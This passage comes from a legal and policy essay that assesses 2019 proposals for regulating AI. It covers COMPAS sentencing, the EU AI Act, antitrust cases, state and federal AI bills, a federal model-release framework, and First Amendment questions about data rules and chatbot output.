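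Reproducibility is the most practical of the three because it doesn't require anyone to explain a neural network. An outsider can change one input at a time and compare the results. If a lender's model rejects an applicant but accepts an otherwise identical one from another neighborhood, the tester has a reason to investigate. Chatbots are harder to test this way because they can answer the same question differently each time and companies replace them often. A tester therefore needs many runs and a preserved copy of the version in use.

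### What the rules would have done for Eric Loomis

Prosecutors connected Loomis to a 2013 drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. (Manheim and Kaplan write that he was found guilty for his conduct in the shooting.) COMPAS, the secret scoring program, rated him high-risk based on his criminal record and his answers to a questionnaire, and the judge cited that rating in sentencing him to six years in prison.

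The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on the judge's freedom to disregard the score, Loomis's ability to check his own answers, and the judge's other grounds for the sentence. For future cases, it required a written warning about the program's secrecy and limitations.

The sixth item in the 2019 outline, non-delegation, would ban leaving decisions about fundamental rights to machines. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, it would probably have changed nothing for Loomis, because a judge made the final decision. A stricter version could require the person deciding to understand the machine's output, as California's privacy rules do. The judge could hardly have met that requirement while the vendor kept the formula secret, so a non-delegation rule would have little effect without a right of access.

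Access would have shown Loomis's lawyers how much each answer counted and whether anyone had tested the program on Wisconsin defendants. If they had found an error, reproducibility would have let an expert correct it and rerun the program. Loomis would have had evidence to argue from, though his sentence might have stayed the same.

Some useful tests don't require the code. Journalists at ProPublica compared COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people in Florida with their later arrests. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been wrongly labeled higher risk. The vendor replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either race. Researchers then proved that an imperfect score generally cannot be fair in both senses when the groups' rates of reoffending differ. Testing can show that a choice between the two kinds of fairness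 is needed, but a legislature or court has to make it.

Opacity is also less of an obstacle here than it seems. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College, found that a formula using only age and number of past convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. A state could therefore require a formula that anyone can read and lose little accuracy.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, comes closer to these remedies than any American statute. It bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Tools that help judges apply the law and systems meant to influence how people vote are classed as "high-risk". Their makers must test the data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Regulators can inspect the training data and, as a last resort, the source code. In May 2026, however,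 EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover.

### Constitutional doctrines and vague duties

Manheim and Kaplan also want Congress to override the state action doctrine, the third-party doctrine and the requirement of discriminatory intent, but Congress cannot repeal the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Constitution. They recognize this for state action and propose parallel statutory rights that would bind private companies, as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 does. Congress could create such rights, but it would have to specify what they are and which companies they bind.

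Under the third-party doctrine, people largely lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company. In 2018 the Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine by requiring a warrant for extended phone location records, but agencies could still buy similar data from brokers. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. Federal policy has moved away from the proposal on intent. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against unintentional discrimination.

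Several other items are too vague to enact as written. Manheim and Kaplan call for "enforcement of ethical principles" without saying whose principles or who would enforce them, and their footnote mentions only a new college at MIT that will teach AI ethics. Their other addition to Asimov's laws, the primacy of "human well-being and values", would leave a developer guessing what the law forbids. "Accountability" and "responsibility" could become law as rules on who pays for damage. The EU has done some of this with a new product liability directive that treats software as a product and covers products first sold after December 9, 2026.

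Congress could once pass a vague statute and let an agency work out the meaning. That has been much riskier since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The outline also doesn't specify an agency to enforce it. In 2025, the Federal Election Commission, which is responsible for campaign finance, lost the quorum it needs to act.

### Breaking up large companies

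The eighth item would limit the market power of AI companies, with divestiture (the forced sale of part of a business) "where appropriate". Manheim and Kaplan report that Facebook had bought 67 companies, Amazon 91 and Google 214. They describe these purchases as eliminating competitors, though many of the companies were not rivals. They also contrast American inaction with the European Commission's large fines.

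American law does not forbid a company to be large or politically powerful. The government must show that the company gained or kept a monopoly by unlawfully excluding competitors, and even then judges are reluctant to order a breakup. A trial judge ordered Microsoft broken up in 2000, but an appeals court reversed the order the next year.

Antitrust enforcement has revived since the article appeared, but by the end of 2025 no court had ordered a breakup. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. In September 2025 he refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser, partly because generative AI had brought new competition. He barred exclusive distribution deals, including for Google's AI app, and ordered the company to share some search data with rivals. Another judge found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized parts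 of online advertising, and the government asked her to order the sale of its ad exchange. Meta won its case in November 2025, when a third judge held that it no longer had a monopoly because it competes with TikTok and YouTube.

Divestiture might not do much for privacy anyway. An independent Instagram would still make its money from targeted advertising. The order to share search data gives more companies access to information about users, although the judge required privacy safeguards.

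### State laws and the attempts to override them

The states have moved faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws provide some of the transparency proposed in the 2019 outline, but their main purpose is to prevent catastrophes, and they do little about profiling or the manipulation of voters.

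Congress has repeatedly considered overriding such laws. In May 2025, the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then drafted a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the override would apply to state laws on AI development, so it might still allow state rules on how people use AI, such as the bot law.

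Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would set uniform national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and place heavier duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The audits resemble the outside testing that Manheim and Kaplan wanted, but they would address different dangers.

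Senators were working on a stronger bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block a model's release. Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text.

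### The "major event" and the federal framework

Manheim and Kaplan thought it might take "a major event or systemic reconfiguration" for Congress to adopt their wish list. Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities was something like a major event. The response came from the president instead of Congress, and it concerned cybersecurity.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Developers of the most capable models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The order describes this framework as voluntary and says that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

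Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for approval before launching it broadly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The center is liberal and often criticizes the president, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion. The episode supports that conclusion, since a company that has watched a competitor lose access to its market is not free to refuse a government request.

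The administration finished the framework in August without publishing it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who may see it. The federal government now has more control over the release of AI than Manheim and Kaplan proposed, but without the statute or the transparency they wanted. For example, the Center for American Progress says the administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner, with early access to the newest models, and refuse the Democrats. The center does not claim that this has happened, but outsiders have no way to check.

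## The First Amendment objection and Manheim's reply, 2011 to 2026

The 2019 article says little about the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Manheim and Kaplan write that the amendment apparently protects false campaign statements, citing *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a man who had lied about receiving the Medal of Honor. They also complain that platforms have speech rights but no duty to respect their users' speech rights. They never ask whether their own proposals would survive a First Amendment challenge, although several would regulate what companies publish, disclose or do with information.

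Courts usually apply strict scrutiny when a law targets speech for its content. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. When a law has some other target, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that the law serve an important interest and use means substantially related to it.

### Limits on using data

Under a 2007 Vermont law, pharmacies needed a doctor's consent to sell that doctor's prescribing records for use in drug marketing. The Supreme Court struck the law down 6–3 in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that creating and sharing information is speech. The law had singled out one use, marketing, and one group of speakers, drug companies, while researchers could still buy the same records. The decision is awkward for Manheim and Kaplan because Vermont's law required a form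 of opt-in consent.

Kennedy's opinion also contains the best reply. He suggested Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had generally kept the records confidential and allowed their sale in only a few situations, as the federal health privacy statute does. By that reasoning, the broad privacy law Manheim and Kaplan want is easier to defend than a rule against one kind of marketing.

Later rulings mostly support this. In 2020 a federal judge refused to strike down a Maine law that requires internet providers to get customers' consent before using or selling their data. In 2021 an Illinois judge allowed a suit against Clearview AI to go ahead under the state's biometric consent law. The company had built a face-recognition database from photos posted online. Both judges applied intermediate scrutiny. But in 1999 a federal appeals court had already thrown out an opt-in consent rule for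 telephone companies because regulators had not shown that an opt-out would be inadequate.

The longest dispute has been over California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which limits what online businesses may do with children's data. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the act took effect. In 2023 a federal judge blocked the whole act, relying partly on *Sorrell* to treat the data limits as limits on speech. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set aside most of that order but kept the block on requiring businesses to report on and reduce the risk that children would see harmful material. The trial judge then blocked the whole act again. This time she found that NetChoice was unlikely to win its free-speech challenge to the data limits, but likely to show that they were too vague.

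The Ninth Circuit agreed about the vagueness on March 12, 2026. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that the data limits and a ban on manipulative design did not clearly define what they prohibited. One data limit, for example, forbids using a child's information in ways that a business has reason to know are "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being. The court lifted the block on the act as a whole and on its requirement to estimate users' ages, because NetChoice had not built the record needed to challenge a law in all its applications.

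Both sides claimed victory. NetChoice counts five of the six provisions it challenged as still blocked, while EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) calls the decision a rebuke to NetChoice. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the act might stay unenforceable for some time, since NetChoice could renew its challenge. For the 2019 proposals, the reason for the ruling matters more than the number of provisions blocked. A legislature can fix vagueness by redrafting a law, and the Ninth Circuit did not hold that limits on data are unconstitutional, which redrafting could not fix.

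### Election lies and platform immunity

Manheim and Kaplan do not propose banning false campaign statements, and the rulings since *Alvarez* suggest that such a ban would fail. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) quotes the four-justice plurality in *Alvarez*, which rejected the idea that false statements receive no First Amendment protection. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's law against lies in campaigns.

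More than half the states have nevertheless passed laws on election deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images, video or audio of candidates. California passed two in 2024, after Christopher Kohls posted a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. One law let people sue over deceptive election content and required a label on satire. Judge John Mendez blocked most of it that October, noting that the required label would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video. In August 2025 he struck the law down under the First Amendment. He also struck down the other law, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with Section 230.

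A Minnesota law has fared better so far. Kohls and a state legislator asked a federal judge to block it, and in January 2025 she refused, without finding the law constitutional. She found that it did not cover Kohls's labeled parodies and that the legislator had waited too long to sue.

The second California law resembles Manheim and Kaplan's plan to put conditions on platforms' immunity. Congress could avoid the conflict with Section 230 by amending it, but the First Amendment problem would remain. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full scope. But the majority also said that choosing and arranging other people's posts in a feed is expressive activity, and that the government may not interfere with that activity to achieve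 what it considers a better balance of views. The Florida case continues. Masnick (2026) reported that in June 2026 Judge Robert Hinkle denied both sides a ruling without trial and again treated moderation as protected activity.

Congress granted platforms their immunity and could repeal it entirely, as defenders of the proposal can point out. But the government generally may not require someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. Taking immunity away from platforms that leave up too much "disinformation" would push them to remove lawful speech that officials dislike. Conditions unrelated to viewpoint, such as checking who buys political advertisements, would be much safer constitutionally.

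The majority in *Moody* also said it was not deciding whether the First Amendment protects feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online. In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves moderation to an AI tool. These open questions matter for a California law that bars platforms from showing children algorithmic feeds without parental consent. In August 2026 a federal judge again refused to block the law, telling Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms which predict what a user will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Rules about how platforms amplify posts may therefore be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than rules about which posts they keep.

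Some election deception is also punishable without a law against lying. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission didn't need a deepfake statute to fine the consultant responsible $6 million for faking the caller ID. Disclosure rules, which Manheim and Kaplan emphasize, have also fared well in court. Eight of the nine justices upheld them for campaign spending in *Citizens United* (2010), which also freed corporations to spend on elections. But in 2019 a federal appeals court stopped Maryland from making newspapers' websites publish details of the political ads they carried, so a duty on publishers is legally riskier than a duty on ad buyers.

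### Disclosure by AI developers

A company covered by the 2019 transparency proposals could object that the government was forcing it to speak, which normally triggers strict scrutiny. The main exception comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising. It lets the government require a business to state purely factual, uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

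Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, apply these rules to a proposal that AI companies publish reports on harmful outputs, including how they define each kind of harm, how often it occurs and how well their filters work. They note that most compelled-speech cases involve a duty to carry someone else's message, which such reports do not require. They also expect courts to be stricter the more broadly a duty applies.

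Asking a company to define harm is the riskiest part. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court reasoned that companies would have to take positions on contested political questions in those reports. The duty it blocked in the children's code had a similar flaw. A list of the datasets used to train a model is closer to an ingredient label, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California in December 2025 over such a requirement, arguing that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets.

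Atkinson and colleagues review cases from around 2000 in which appeals courts held that source code is expressive because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Junger v. Daley* the court still applied only intermediate scrutiny, since the export rule was aimed at what encryption software did. An audit of how a lending model treats applicants likewise concerns what the software does. A requirement that developers get a license before releasing a model, which the 2019 proposals don't include, would be harder to defend because courts presume that advance restraints on speech are invalid.

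Manheim and Kaplan's European regulatory models would face the same objections. In a talk summarized in Princeton CITP's *Balancing Free Speech & Safety* (2025), the researcher Inyoung Cheong argued that American companies could plausibly challenge rules like those in the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act, and might well win. She suggested giving more weight to the rights of listeners.

### Manheim and Atik on AI outputs

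Manheim took up the First Amendment in *AI Outputs and the Limited Reach of the First Amendment*, written with Jeffery Atik, another Loyola law professor, for a symposium in the Washburn Law Journal (Winter 2024). By then chatbots had raised the question of whether text written by a machine is speech at all, which the 2019 article had not discussed.

Manheim and Atik argue that the First Amendment generally does not protect AI output. In a passage quoted by Atkinson and colleagues, they argue that the Constitution protects "the freedom of speech" rather than speech as such, and that "Freedom is a quality that only humans enjoy." They ask what it would mean for an AI to be free to speak, or to believe in a religion. Atkinson and colleagues also credit them with the argument that generative AI cannot be a speaker because it does not take part in communication. In a 2023 working paper, they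 limited their claim to output that does more than adapt or report a human's words, according to a footnote in Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*.

Manheim and Atik warn that if AI outputs are speech, courts probably could not treat AI as a product or hold anyone liable for harmful outputs. Companies could also gain "free rein to collect and use personal information", because they would be using the data to produce protected speech. A good part of the privacy program that Manheim and Kaplan proposed in 2019 would then be unconstitutional.

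The warning about data seems exaggerated. Newspaper articles are protected speech, but a reporter who breaks into an office to get documents still commits burglary, and the Supreme Court held in 1991 that the press must obey generally applicable laws. The 2023 ruling on California's children's code gave the warning some support, but that ruling carries less weight now that the same judge has found the free-speech case against the data limits weak.

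The warning about liability is more serious. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* applies that reasoning to chatbots. But the court also suggested that software that fails to work as designed might count as a product, so *Winter* does not settle the question of liability for chatbots.

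A later case also left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. The judge let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed, treating the app as a product for that purpose. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that no appeals court reviewed the ruling because the case settled in January 2026. The essay contrasts the case with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which ChatGPT had falsely described a radio host as an embezzler. A Georgia judge treated the chatbot's output much as she would have treated a newspaper's and ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the host could not show the level of fault that the First Amendment requires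 public figures to prove.

### Whose speech is it?

Other opponents of First Amendment protection for AI output reach Manheim and Atik's conclusion for different reasons. Salib (2024) argues that AI output is nobody's speech, because an AI has no constitutional rights and a system built to produce almost any statement does not express its creator's views, any more than a child's remarks express her parents'. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy require "speech certainty", which Columbia Journalism Review explains as the idea that a speaker must know what he said when he said it. Atkinson and colleagues look for human intent, and observe that AI companies disclaim their models' output. They also cite models' factual errors, but that evidence quickly goes out of date, and a model that made no mistakes could still lack intent.

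Atkinson and colleagues concede that the more a developer directs a model's output, the more likely the First Amendment is to protect it. Under a test based on intent, a company that trained its chatbot to support one party would therefore have a stronger constitutional claim than one that tried to keep its chatbot neutral, even though the partisan chatbot is the one that would worry Manheim and Kaplan.

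The stronger objection is that the First Amendment protects readers and listeners as well as speakers. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson agree that AI programs have no rights, but argue that users have a right to receive the output and use it in their own speech. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, likewise says that restrictions on AI may raise serious problems when they affect human speakers or audiences. The Supreme Court relied on readers' rights in 1965, when it struck down a rule that made Americans ask the post office in writing for communist propaganda from abroad. Atkinson and colleagues reply that a listener has a right only to someone's speech, and that nobody has a right to hear a parrot. Their argument is too broad, because it would let the government forbid a chatbot to criticize the president on the ground that no human wrote the criticism. People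 consult chatbots about candidates and laws, so this power would let the government control a major source of political information.

Among defenders of protection, Barthold (2026), of the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, takes the broadest view. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, he argues that most current proposals, such as banning AI companions for minors, regulate content and fail strict scrutiny. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) also thinks many outputs are protected. But in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, he notes that courts can still punish defamation and other speech the First Amendment doesn't protect, and he expects privacy and disclosure rules to face intermediate scrutiny more often than strict. His position leaves Congress much more room to regulate than Barthold's, and it fits the rulings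 on data better.

If the First Amendment protects only human speech, someone has to prove which speech is human, a problem Branum raised in Lawfare (2026). A person who edits a chatbot's draft of a letter to the editor could hardly document which ideas were hers, and a state that demanded such proof could silence people who had written every word themselves. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* considers borrowing from copyright law, which asks how much a human contributed. In its example, a man tells an AI system to bring down every politician who wants to regulate AI, and the system chooses the targets, words and images on its own. A test based on human contribution would protect the letter writer and let a state restrict the automated campaign, but it would be hard to apply to the many cases in between.

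### Which proposals would survive

Most of the 2019 proposals would survive even if courts fully protected AI outputs as speech, because they regulate other things. Security standards, privacy by design and private lawsuits over misused data concern how companies handle information. A ban on letting machines decide questions of fundamental rights would cover acts with legal effects, such as refusing bail or a loan. Credit law has long required lenders to give reasons for turning people down. Antitrust law has applied to the press since the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press in 1945. Limits on the government's access to data don't restrict anyone's speech.

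Whether rules on consent, outside audits and access to training data would survive a First Amendment challenge would depend on how they were drafted. They would be safest if they applied to all companies alike and required facts rather than opinions. The law professor Alexander Tsesis warns in Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* that treating models as speakers would subject rules on transparency, labeling and data to strict scrutiny. His warning is too pessimistic about factual disclosures in commerce, which courts review more leniently under *Zauderer*. It is more plausible for the proposal that every autonomous system identify itself, because that rule would cover even a bot that posts satire or poetry. California's narrower bot law would be easier to defend.

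The proposed law on the "primacy of human well-being and values" would probably fail if regulators applied it to what chatbots say, since officials would be deciding which answers are good for people. Manheim and Atik's theory would protect both that proposal and the bot rule from a First Amendment challenge, though the proposal would still face the objection that it is too vague. The theory would do little for the condition on platform immunity, which is the most vulnerable proposal. People wrote most of the posts in the Russian campaign of 2016, and the Americans who read those posts and the platforms that carried them have First Amendment rights whether or not a machine does.
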